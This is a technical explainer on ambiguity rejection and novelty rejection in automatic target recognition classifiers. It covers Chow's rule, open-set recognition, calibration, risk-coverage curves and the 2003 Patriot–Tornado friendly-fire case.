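# Ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection in military target recognition

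## Two different reasons to withhold a label

Automatic target recognition uses software to find objects in sensor data and name their type, such as tank, truck or missile launcher. The sensor may be a camera, a thermal imager or a synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image from echoes collected along the sensor's path. The software learns from labelled examples, so it can name only the types in its training data, called known types. Any other type of object, such as a newly fielded vehicle or a farm tractor, is an unseen type.

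A recogniser with a reject option may withhold a label and leave the image to a person or another sensor. There are two good reasons to do this. In ambiguity rejection, two or more known types explain the input about equally well. In novelty rejection, no known type explains it well. An operator sees no label in either case, but a test for ambiguity compares the known types with one another, while a test for novelty compares the input with the training data as a whole.

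### From image to label

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, trace the classical design to a system that Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, proposed in 1993. The system first scans a large scene quickly and keeps only the regions that might hold a target. It then examines each region more closely to remove false alarms from natural clutter. A classifier then extracts features from the remaining regions and assigns each a type.

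A feature is a number computed from the image. Zhou and colleagues give two examples: the arrangement of scattering centres (the spots on a vehicle that return strong echoes) and contour moments, which summarise the shape of an outline. Engineers once designed such features by hand, but a neural network learns them during training. Both methods turn the image into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis for each feature. If the features are good, images of the same type of target lie close together.

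From this point the classifier computes one score for each known type, and a standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of type *k* is

p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j),

where s_k is the score of type *k* and the sum runs over all the known types. Suppose the scores are 2.0 for tank, 1.0 for truck and 0.1 for launcher. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which add up to 11.21, and dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The probabilities sum to one whatever the image showed, because the list of types is fixed and has no entry for anything else.

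The largest probability is the recogniser's confidence, here 0.66. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) describes it as a widely used basis for rejection. The recogniser returns the most probable type if the confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise returns nothing. The image above gets the label "tank" at a threshold of 0.6 but no label at 0.8. If the confidence is informative, a higher threshold leaves fewer errors among the returned labels. It also lowers coverage, the share of known-type inputs that receive a label. The best threshold depends on how harmful an error is relative to a rejection, and Chow's rule expresses this balance as a formula.

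### Overlap and empty space

Plotting each training image as a dot, with two features as the axes, gives a cluster of tanks and a cluster of trucks that overlap along one side. A new image in the overlap has roughly equal numbers of tanks and trucks as neighbours. The training set holds plenty of images like it, but the two features do not distinguish the types there. A new image in a far corner of the plot, where no training image fell, has no neighbours. The line that separates tanks from trucks can still place that corner on the truck side, but no data supports the line that far out.

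The fullest formal account of this picture comes from Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey that the journal *Machine Learning* published in revised form in 2024. They start from a standard identity. Imagine training the recogniser many times over, each time on a fresh sample of training data. If one measures error by squared difference, the expected error at an input x splits into three terms:

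expected error = noise + bias² + variance.

Noise is the spread of true answers among objects that share the measurement x. Bias is the gap between the average prediction of all those recognisers and the average true answer. Variance is the extent to which the recognisers' predictions differ from one another. Hendrickx and colleagues assign ambiguity rejection to inputs where noise or bias is high, and novelty rejection to inputs where variance is high. Noise is high in the strip where the clusters mix. Bias is high where the model's form doesn't suit the problem, such as when a straight line has to follow a curved boundary. Variance is high in the empty corner, because no training data constrains the predictions there and each recogniser extrapolates differently.

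They call the two scenarios mutually exclusive, which is a stronger claim than the identity supports. The terms add, and noise and variance can both be large at the same input. For example, two vehicles may look alike from a sensor angle that also has few training images.

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) attributes ambiguity to overlapping classes and mistakes in the training labels, and novelty to rare objects or a change in the data between training and use. The survey by Hendrickx and colleagues describes the causes of novelty in more detail. The people who collected the data may have missed some kinds of input, or a class may have had so few examples that it was ignored in training. New kinds of input may also appear later, including inputs an adversary makes to mislead the system.

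In a medical example from the survey, van der Plas and colleagues trained a sleep-stage classifier on recordings from adults only. Its accuracy was 77.7% on adults and 66.8% on children. They added an outlier detector, which rejected the predictions for most of the children. This avoided some errors but also discarded correct labels, since about two in three of the labels for children were right. The word "novelty" often covers both unfamiliar examples of a known class and examples of an unknown class. The children's recordings were unfamiliar, but their sleep stages were on the classifier's list, so it could still choose the right answer. The same is true of a known tank under a camouflage net. An unseen type of vehicle is not on the list, so a classifier cannot label it correctly, however well it chooses among the known types.

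### From smudged letters to open sets

The reject option began with machines that read print. Chow's *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957) treated reading as a problem in statistical decision theory. Worn type and electrical noise corrupt the characters, the consequences of each possible decision have preassigned weights, and the best system minimises the expected loss. An alternative version minimises the error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between errors and rejections, which can be used to calculate the error rate from how the rejection rate varies with the threshold.

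The classical theory of rejection depends on every input belonging to a known class, as a smudged letter still belongs to the alphabet. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplhám, 2025) points out that the theory assumes complete knowledge of how inputs and labels occur together. Under that assumption nothing can be new, so the only reason to reject an input is that the evidence is mixed.

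In 1993, Dubuisson and Masson added a "distance reject" for inputs that lie far from the training data. It pools the training data of all types, estimates their density around a new input, and withholds a label when the density falls below a threshold. The result doesn't depend on which type the input most resembles. They contrasted this with Chow's ambiguity rejection, which is meant for inputs that lie among the training data.

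Twenty years later the same problem surfaced in computer vision, where researchers had mostly tested their systems on the classes they had trained them on. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, 2013) called this "closed set" evaluation and formally defined open-set recognition, which means naming known types correctly while flagging inputs that belong to none of them. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier learns to separate dogs from frogs and birds. Its boundary is a flat plane, so it labels any image on one side "dog", including one of a raccoon, however far that image lies from any picture of a dog.

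Scheirer and colleagues named the region far from known data "open space" and proposed a way to charge a classifier for claiming it. Their open space risk is a fraction:

open space risk = (volume of open space labelled as the type) / (total volume labelled as the type).

A plane that assigns half of all space to "dog" scores badly, because most of that half is empty. Training should then minimise a weighted sum of this risk and the ordinary error on the training data. This makes the limit on how far a label may reach part of the training objective, whereas Dubuisson and Masson (1993) used a separate check on each input. Somebody still has to decide how far from the data open space begins, without examples of the unseen types to guide the choice, since by definition nobody has any.

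More recently, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues used conformal prediction to show both kinds of rejection in the output. The method tests each label by measuring how strange the input would be as a further example of that type, and keeps the label if the input is not too strange. With two known types, keeping both labels is an ambiguity rejection and keeping neither is a novelty rejection. The user sets in advance how often the true label may fail its test, so some ordinary inputs can also come back with no label. An empty result therefore suggests an unseen type but does not prove there is one.

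### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Much of the literature instead distinguishes aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself, like that of a fair coin. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, usually described as the kind that more data would reduce. Ruggieri and Pugnana give the common mapping, in which ambiguity rejection deals with aleatoric uncertainty and novelty rejection deals with the part of epistemic uncertainty that comes from estimating a model on limited data. This mapping is a reasonable first guide, but several parts of it are disputed.

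Surveys differ on how to treat errors that arise from a model of the wrong form. Hendrickx and colleagues class them as epistemic but put them under ambiguity rejection, whereas Ruggieri and Pugnana handle them separately, by choosing among several models. Aleatoric uncertainty is also less fixed than the coin example suggests. *JUCAL* (2026) counts class overlap as aleatoric but notes that measuring additional features can reduce it. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) says more generally that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the chosen class of models. A tank and a truck that overlap in radar may be distinguishable in a thermal image, so an ambiguity rejection can be a reason for a target recogniser to look again with another sensor.

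Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as uncertainty that more data can reduce, conflicts with the usual measure of it. In Young's construction, all the training data come from one region, where the labels are coin flips, while a hidden fact fixes the label in another region. The standard measure (the mutual information between the hidden fact and the label in question) classes all the uncertainty about the second region as epistemic. Yet no amount of data from the first region reduces that uncertainty, although a single observation from the second removes it. Similarly, another ten thousand images of the known tanks and trucks, taken in the same way, may reveal very little about a vehicle that was never among them.

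In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) challenge the link between epistemic uncertainty and novelty by comparing how each is measured. They define epistemic uncertainty as regret, the excess error of a predictor over the best possible one. The ideal score for detecting unfamiliar inputs is a density ratio, how often an input occurs among unfamiliar data divided by how often it occurs among familiar data, and it does not depend on the predictor's errors. They tested fourteen methods on image sets in which several people had labelled each image, and found that some ranked at the top on one task and at the bottom on the other. A good record at estimating epistemic uncertainty is thus weak evidence that a method will catch unseen types.

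Regret, counted in wrong labels, is oddly zero for a vehicle type missing from the label list, because every available label is wrong and even the best possible recogniser confined to the list must err. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) has a third category that fits this case better, ontological uncertainty, which concerns whether the variables, categories and models in use are adequate. A novelty test may reject both a missing type and a known tank seen from an unfamiliar angle, but the first is a fault in the categories and the second is an ordinary gap in knowledge. When specifying or judging a recogniser, it is safer to state which inputs each test should reject than to ask for a system that "handles epistemic uncertainty".

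### A recogniser with one feature

A toy recogniser makes the difference concrete enough to calculate. It measures a single feature x, scaled so that zero lies midway between its two known types. Tanks follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean −2 and standard deviation 1. Trucks follow the same curve around +2. The two types are equally common. The height of each curve gives the density of that type's measurements at x:

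p(x | tank) = exp(−(x + 2)² / 2) / √(2π)

p(x | truck) = exp(−(x − 2)² / 2) / √(2π)

About 95% of tanks measure between −4 and 0, and about 95% of trucks between 0 and 4. The clusters therefore meet around zero, and almost no tanks or trucks measure below −6 or above 6.

The sensor now measures three objects. The first has x = 0.3, close to the midpoint, and could be either a tank or a truck. The second is a vehicle of a type missing from the training data, and has x = 8, six standard deviations above the average truck. The third is a decoy built to imitate a truck, and has x = 2.1, very close to the average truck.

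## Deciding what counts as an unseen type

The vehicle at x = 8 is unseen only because the toy recogniser's label list contains just tanks and trucks. Suppose it is a launcher. If the engineers collect images of launchers and add that label, the vehicle becomes a known type, although its measurement hasn't changed. The list also determines which measurements are ambiguous. Merging the two labels into "vehicle" removes the ambiguity at x = 0.3, since both explanations now give the same answer. Splitting "tank" into two variants that measure alike makes every tank ambiguous. Someone therefore has to decide what goes on the list, and what should happen to everything outside it, before anyone can choose a test.

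*Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) likewise defines unseen inputs by the label list. It examines novelty tests built on networks trained without labels, which are attractive because labelling is expensive. Such a network is trained on a substitute task, such as matching two altered copies of one picture, and in theory it keeps only the information that task needs. The paper proves that if the labels depend on features unrelated to the substitute task, the network keeps no information about the labels, and every novelty test built on it must fail. In the paper's example, the unseen classes were facial expressions, and the network made little use of mouths and eyebrows. A radar network might similarly learn to tell images apart by the vehicle's heading and keep little information about the gun barrel that distinguishes two types.

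The proof requires complete independence, but features learned without labels often carry some information about type. In *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Inkawhich (2023) trained a network on about 100,000 unlabelled radar images, 90% of them of ships. A small classifier on top of the network then needed only 25 labelled images per type to identify ten types of vehicle with about 90% accuracy. The vehicles came from MSTAR, a public set of measured radar images, and none had appeared in the unlabelled data. Such features can work, but a builder has to check them against the label list the system will use.

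### A change of class and a change of appearance

A type missing from the list is a semantic shift (a change of class), while a listed tank seen from an unfamiliar angle is a covariate shift (a change of appearance). The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) found that most work detects only semantic shift, while some also flags covariate shift because it lowers accuracy. The survey also gives a broader definition of what to flag, namely inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize", and this definition suits a buyer's specification.

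This does not settle how large the change must be. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) found no clear consensus on which changes of meaning, at what level of detail, make an input count as unseen. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that changes in meaning and appearance can also occur together. For example, a tank with new armour and a new turret looks different and may also be a new variant.

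*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a novelty test flags images that the recogniser can still label. The researchers, who work mainly at US Navy and Air Force research centres, trained 50 copies of a network to name ten types of vehicle from simulated radar images with heavy random noise added. Their novelty test measured the distance, in the network's feature space, from a new image to the nearest reference image, and flagged the new image if that distance exceeded 99% of the distances among the reference images. Separately, they called a set of images "in-task" if the network still labelled it well. The table gives the range over the four networks they studied in detail.

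| Images | Flagged as outliers | Correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with the training noise | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without the noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Measured, at similar elevation angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Measured, at about 30° elevation | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects; pure noise | 100% | No correct label on the list |

On the clean simulated images, the test flagged 891 of 1,345 as outliers for one network, which had labelled 98.2% of those 891 correctly. A system that withheld every flagged label would have discarded about 875 correct answers. The flag was more useful on the measured images, where the same network correctly labelled 76% of the unflagged images and 52% of the flagged ones. Rainey and colleagues concluded that their outlier test is a poor proxy for whether an input is out of task. However, the only new classes in the experiment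 were small objects and noise, so the results measure how many known vehicles the test rejects but not whether it would flag an unseen type of vehicle.

Inkawhich's earlier experiment did include unseen vehicles. The recogniser learned from images taken at 17° elevation, with some vehicle types held back. At 15°, its scores separated known and held-back types fairly well. At 30°, known types scored nearly as low as held-back ones, so a threshold strict enough to reject the held-back types would also have rejected most of the known vehicles, and a looser one would have accepted many held-back types. A builder in this position must decide which error is worse or collect training images at the steeper angle.

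### Near and far unseen types

An unseen type is called near if it closely resembles a known type and far if it resembles none. Researchers disagree about what sort of resemblance matters. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) distinguishes similarity in appearance from similarity in meaning, and calls an image near if it looks like a known class but means something else. In *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for novelty tests, near sets differ from the training data only in class, while far sets also differ plainly in visual style. An inflatable tank, for example, looks like a real one but has a very different meaning. Appearance is the more useful measure for target recognition because the recogniser has only the sensor's data.

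The distinction matters because success against far types is weak evidence of success against near ones. Inkawhich reported AUROC, the chance that the system rates a randomly chosen unseen input as less familiar than a randomly chosen known one. With 25 training images per type, the best version reached 99.5% against random noise and 84% against held-back vehicles.

Sorting images into known and unseen also takes judgement. OpenOOD removed 1,207 images from one supposedly unseen set because they showed known classes. Inkawhich dropped the simulated tanks and bulldozers from a test set because they might have counted as either known or unseen. A recogniser in the field will still encounter doubtful cases like these.

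### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

Builders usually know about many objects that they don't want the system to name. *Open Set Recognition of Aircraft in Aerial Imagery using Synthetic Template Models* (Bapst, Tran and colleagues, 2017) uses three categories that Scheirer, Jain and Boult set out in 2014. Known classes are the targets, known unknowns are non-targets that appear in training as labelled negative examples, and unknown unknowns are classes that training never included. Bapst's team, at Sandia National Laboratories in the US, wanted to find two aircraft, the C-130 transport and the P-3 patrol plane. Other aircraft in their overhead images served as known unknowns.

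*Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) added a category, "unknown knowns", for classes that have no training images but are described in some other way. An example would be a launcher that analysts know from its published dimensions but that no friendly radar has imaged. The description might let a system do more than reject the launcher.

A known unknown appears in training, so it is not an unseen type. If the training set includes farm tractors and buses under the label "other", the classifier can compare "other" with "tank" as it compares any two labels, and an image halfway between them calls for ambiguity rejection. This works well for objects that the builder can list and photograph, but it doesn't extend reliably to other objects. The survey *Learning and the Unknown* argues that neither a background class nor the rejection of uncertain inputs is enough,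 because an unknown input may not produce an uncertain output. An "other" label learned from tractors and buses covers their part of feature space, and a new missile launcher may fall outside it.

### Labels at several levels

Hierarchical labels arrange the types in a tree. "Vehicle" might divide into "tracked" and "wheeled", and "tracked" into "tank" and "howitzer". A system that can't identify the type can then stop at a higher level and return "tracked vehicle, type unknown", which gives an operator more information than a rejection alone.

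Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2025), in *ProHOC*, built such a system at Chalmers University of Technology and the Swedish defence company Saab. They train a separate network for each level of the tree, and at each branching point they add an outcome for "none of the known types below". No training images exist for that outcome, so they estimate its probability from the lower network's doubts:

s = H + (1 − K)

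P(type unknown | tracked) = s / (s + K).

Here K is the total probability that the lower network assigns to the known tracked types. H is the entropy of that probability's split among those types, and is higher when the split is more even. Suppose the upper network assigns "tracked" a probability of 0.95, and the lower one assigns 0.45 to tank, 0.40 to howitzer, 0.10 to truck and 0.05 to launcher. Then K is 0.85, H is 0.69 and s is 0.84, so the chance of an unknown type, given a tracked vehicle, is about 0.50. Multiplying by 0.95 gives 0.47 for "tracked, type unknown", compared with 0.25 for tank and 0.22 for howitzer, so the system returns the coarser label.

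A blurred image of an ordinary tank could produce the same numbers. The entropy is high because two known types have nearly equal probabilities, which is a reason for ambiguity rejection. The formula therefore does not distinguish ambiguity from novelty. Wallin and colleagues accept this because they prefer a correct coarse label to a wrong specific one. But an operator could take "type unknown" as a report of new equipment. "Tracked vehicle, type not determined" is safer unless a separate novelty test supports the claim that the type is new.

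Wallin and colleagues tested the method on photographs of aircraft labelled by manufacturer, family and variant, such as Boeing, 747 and 747-200. Averaged over classes, it identified 78.0% of known variants correctly and placed 22.7% of unseen aircraft at the right coarser level. An ordinary classifier identified 84.7% of known variants correctly but placed no unseen aircraft at the right level. When the researchers gave the networks the level to use, accuracy on unseen aircraft rose to 67.6%, so much of the difficulty lies in choosing the level.

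The method also assumes that types on the same branch look alike, but many trees group types by other criteria. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a large radar dataset of vehicles, sorts them by purpose, structure, size and mass. It classes dual-purpose pickups as trucks, though they may look more like cars in sensor data. The upper levels of a recogniser's tree should follow differences that the sensor can measure, even if an army's equipment catalogue divides the vehicles differently.

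In later work, *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification*, Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2026) tested labels on photographs of plants and animals. High probability went with high accuracy for labels that named a species, but not for coarse labels, which named a broader group. Many of the errors were labels that were correct but too general, and 59.2% of the coarse labels were either exactly right or too general in this way. When the probabilities of a group and everything beneath it were added up, high values of the sum did go with high accuracy. In the vehicle example, a high sum supports the statement "this is a tracked vehicle" but doesn't show whether its type is known.

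### The Tornado and the Patriot battery

On 22 March 2003 a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry, the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters.

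The system classified the aircraft using programmed criteria, which covered flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. The criteria had to fit many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the inquiry called them "very broad". The Tornado met them as it began its descent to base. The battery crew sent an IFF signal, got no answer, and had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

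Friendly aircraft were the most common objects in that airspace. The US Defense Science Board (2005) counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days, against nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Tornado was thus a familiar object, but its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, that the crew didn't know about. The lack of an IFF reply was treated as evidence of a missile, although an aircraft with a broken IFF doesn't reply either. In Scheirer and colleagues' terms, the missile label covered too much open space. The inquiry held that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

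Tighter criteria would have removed only one of the causes. The inquiry also listed the rules of engagement, crew training, missing IFF codes at the battery, poor communications and the routing of aircraft. Caplin (2004), the defence minister who reported to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. The Defense Science Board said that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Even so, an output such as "descending object, identity unresolved" would have represented the evidence more accurately than the missile symbol on the battery crew's screen.

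### Choosing an output for each case

A new variant of a known tank needs its own label if an operator would respond to it differently, for example because it carries a longer-range weapon or only one side uses it. Otherwise, it should keep the tank's label, and the builder should add images of it to the training set. Until there are images of a variant that needs its own label, the best output is "tank, variant unknown". This is hard to achieve, because a variant resembles the known tank about as closely as an unseen type can. A wholly new type should get the most specific group label that the evidence supports, together with a novelty flag.

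A decoy can be a known type or an unseen one, depending on whether the recognizer's builder has examples of it. If there are examples, the decoy is worth training as its own class, since its position is useful intelligence. In the tree, a decoy truck belongs beside the truck it imitates, because a general "decoy" branch would group objects that look nothing alike. A decoy without examples is an unseen type made to resemble a known one, and armies in current wars use many kinds of decoy. The decoy at x = 2.1 in the toy example would pass any novelty test on that one feature, so only another measurement could reveal it.

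Civilian vehicles that resemble military ones are common and easy to photograph, so most should enter training as known types or known unknowns. An exception is a truck model that both an army and a haulage firm use. Yang and colleagues restrict their definition to labels that someone could work out from the input alone, and "military" is not such a label here. The recogniser should return "truck", and other evidence should be used to decide whether the truck is military.

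A known vehicle in an unfamiliar condition, such as damaged or under a net, should keep its label if trials show that the recogniser still identifies it correctly in that condition. Otherwise, a person should see both the probable label and the novelty flag.

| Case | Wanted output | Test that should produce it |
|---|---|---|
| New variant, same response | The known type's label | Ordinary classification, with the variant in training |
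| New variant, different response | "Tank, variant unknown" | Group label, plus a novelty test against the known variants |
| New type related to known ones | "Tracked vehicle, type unknown" | Group label, plus a novelty test against the known tracked types |
| New type unlike any known one | "Unknown object" | Novelty test against all training data |
| Decoy with training examples | "Decoy", or no label if it is too close to the original | Ordinary classification, then an ambiguity test |
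| Decoy without examples | "Unknown object" | Novelty test, with a second sensor if the first can't tell it from the original |
| Civilian look-alike, different model | "Civilian vehicle", or no label if too close | Ordinary classification, then an ambiguity test |
| Same model in civilian and military use | "Truck", with no claim about its user | Ordinary classification for "truck"; no image test for the user |
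| Known vehicle, unfamiliar condition | Known label where trials support it; otherwise a flag with the probable label | Novelty test, with its threshold checked on that condition |

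## Setting a threshold for ambiguous inputs

Chow's rule sets a confidence threshold from the penalties for a wrong label and for a rejection. In the toy example, the recogniser should name the object at x = 0.3 if its confidence reaches that threshold and reject it otherwise.

### Deriving Chow's rule

Suppose that a correct label costs nothing, a wrong label costs 1 and a rejection costs c. With c = 0.05, one wrong label is as bad as twenty rejections. Let p_max be the posterior probability of the most probable type, meaning its probability once the sensor has measured x. A recogniser that names this type will be wrong with probability 1 − p_max, so

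expected cost of labelling = 1 − p_max

cost of rejecting = c.

Rejecting is cheaper when 1 − p_max is greater than c, which gives the rule:

reject if p_max < 1 − c.

The rule chooses the action with the lower expected loss for every input, so no other rule has a lower average loss. With two types, p_max is never below 0.5, so the recogniser would never reject an input if c were above 0.5. Hendrickx and colleagues therefore require c to be less than 0.5.

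In the toy example tanks and trucks are equally common, so the odds of a truck against a tank are simply the ratio of the heights of the two curves. The logarithm of that ratio is

log-odds = [(x + 2)² − (x − 2)²] / 2 = 4x,

and the probability of a truck is 1 / (1 + exp(−4x)). For c = 0.05 the threshold is 0.95, which corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. The natural logarithm of 19 is 2.94, and dividing by 4 gives 0.74. The rule therefore rejects every input between about −0.74 and 0.74. At x = 0.3 the log-odds are 1.2 and the confidence is 0.77, so the recogniser withholds the label.

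About 10% of known inputs fall in the rejected band. The share of all known inputs that get a wrong label drops from 2.3% to 0.3%, and the average loss drops from 0.023 to 0.003 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.008. For every 1,000 known inputs, the rule withholds about 100 labels, of which about 20 would have been wrong and 80 right. Withholding 80 correct labels to avoid 20 errors is worthwhile only because the loss is 0.05 for a rejection and 1 for an error.

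*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives a general form of the rule that allows some errors to be worse than others. The classifier calculates the expected loss for each possible label and rejects the input if even the lowest is greater than the loss for a rejection. Suppose that calling a truck a tank has a loss of 1, but calling a tank a truck has a loss of only 0.2. The label "tank" still requires the probability of a truck to be below 0.05, but the label "truck" now requires only that the probability of a tank be below 0.25, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The rejected band shrinks to between −0.74 and 0.27, and the object at x = 0.3 gets the label "truck".

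Often nobody can assign a cost to a rejection, because an analyst's time and a strike on the wrong vehicle have no common unit. A buyer can instead set a maximum error rate among the inputs the system labels and ask for the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and ask for the lowest error rate. Franc and colleagues proved that both specifications lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's costs, a single threshold on expected cost (with a random choice for inputs exactly on the threshold, if these are common enough to matter). The three specifications differ only in how they set the threshold.

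### Calibration

Chow's rule needs the true posterior probabilities, but a trained recogniser has only estimates of them. Suppose the toy recogniser learns log-odds of 8x instead of the true 4x. Its labels stay the same because the sign of the log-odds does, but its confidence now reaches 0.95 at x = 0.37. It rejects 4% of known inputs instead of 10%, and labels 0.9% of them wrongly instead of 0.3%. The average cost rises from 0.008 to 0.011, even though the threshold is still the one calculated from the costs.

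A recogniser is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, of which 80 should be correct. To check this, a builder takes labelled images that played no part in training, sorts them into bins by confidence, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct labels. A plot of accuracy against confidence is called a reliability diagram, and a calibrated recogniser's points lie on the diagonal. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE):

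ECE = Σ (share of images in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

The ECE averages over all the bins, so a recogniser with a low ECE can still be badly calibrated near the threshold, where calibration matters most. The builder should check the bins near the threshold separately, including how many images each one holds.

Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of their day were mostly overconfident, with an ECE typically between 4% and 10%. They suggested that once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can still improve its training score by raising its confidence, but the extra confidence isn't justified on new images. The problem has persisted. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. On 1,000 images held back from training, its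 average confidence was 98.1% and its accuracy was 92.4%.

Temperature scaling is the standard correction. It divides every score by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax:

p_k = exp(s_k / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T).

A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. For the image with scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, a temperature of 2 changes the probabilities from 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19. The ranking of the types stays the same, so the label does not change. The builder chooses the temperature, T, that minimises the average of −log(probability of the true type) over a held-out set of labelled images. In the overconfident toy recogniser, T = 2 would turn 8x back into 4x, which would fully correct the overconfidence.

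The method works surprisingly well on real networks, even though they are not wrong by one constant factor. Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for a network trained on photographs in 100 classes, and from 4.3% to 2.4% for one that identified cars by make, model and year. More flexible corrections can make calibration worse when calibration images are scarce. On a set of 200 bird species, a version with thousands of adjustable numbers raised the ECE from 9.2% to 21.1%.

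### The risk-coverage curve

A recogniser can reject well only if its wrong labels tend to have lower confidence than its correct ones. Calibration alone does not ensure this. A recogniser that is right 93% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.93 for every image is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help decide which images to reject. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) treats calibration and the ranking of labels by confidence as separate goals with separate measures.

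The risk-coverage curve measures ranking. To draw it, the builder sorts labelled test images from most to least confident, accepts them one by one, and plots the error rate among the accepted images (the selective risk) against the share accepted. Each point on the curve corresponds to one threshold. The toy example, with correct probabilities, gives these points:

| Rejection cost c | Confidence threshold | Rejected inputs | Coverage | Error rate among labelled inputs |
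|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | None | 100% | 2.3% |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.35 to 0.35 | 96% | 0.99% |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.55 to 0.55 | 93% | 0.58% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.74 to 0.74 | 90% | 0.35% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | −1.15 to 1.15 | 80% | 0.10% |

The first rejections are the most useful. In the table, the first 40 rejections out of 1,000 images remove 13 errors, whereas going from 90% to 80% coverage takes nearly 100 more rejections and removes about two. The average error rate can also mislead. At a threshold of 0.80, about 1% of labelled inputs are wrong, but an input that only just passes the threshold has a 20% chance of being wrong. A buyer who asks for "99% accuracy on labelled targets" may therefore be accepting some labels with a 20% chance of error.

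Gogulapati's network mislabelled 7.1% of 10,000 test images when it labelled them all. When it rejected the images with the lowest confidence, the error rate on the rest fell to 3.1% at 90% coverage, 1.2% at 80% and 0.16% at 50%. Gogulapati also tried scoring each image by its distance in feature space from the average image of its predicted class. Confidence ranked a randomly chosen wrong label as less trustworthy than a randomly chosen correct one 92% of the time, against 82% for distance. Combining the two scores gave worse results than confidence alone. These results come from one training run on one dataset with a simple distance measure. All the images belonged to known classes, so the experiment tested only ambiguity rejection.

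The entropy of the type probabilities did as well as confidence in the same test, though the two differ in theory. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have a lower entropy than 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but the most probable label has the same 40% chance of being wrong in both cases. Chow's rule therefore sets the threshold on confidence when all errors are equally serious.

The low-coverage end of the curve is the least reliable because few images are accepted there. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses a standard inequality to put an upper bound on the chance that a measured error rate is off by more than a given amount. For a discrepancy of more than ten percentage points, the bound is 74% with 50 accepted images, which is too high to be useful, and less than 0.01% with 500.

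### Error guarantees

A measured error rate may look good by luck, so a buyer may want an upper limit on the true rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to attach one to a threshold. The builder applies the threshold to labelled calibration images, counts the m images that receive a label and the k of those labels that are wrong, and solves for b in

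Σ_{j=0..k} C(m, j) b^j (1 − b)^(m−j) = δ,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j images from m. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true error rate were b. The true rate then exceeds b with a probability of at most δ, taken over the random draw of calibration images.

If there are no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)^m = δ. To claim an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence, a builder therefore needs at least 299 labelled calibration images with no errors, and to claim a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence, at least 2,995.

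These figures apply to one threshold fixed in advance. If the builder tries many thresholds and keeps the best, one of them may pass by chance, so the method must divide δ among them. Geifman and El-Yaniv limited the number of trials by using a binary search. Using about 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, they guaranteed an error rate below 1% with 99.9% confidence. The recogniser labelled 79% of a separate set of test images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

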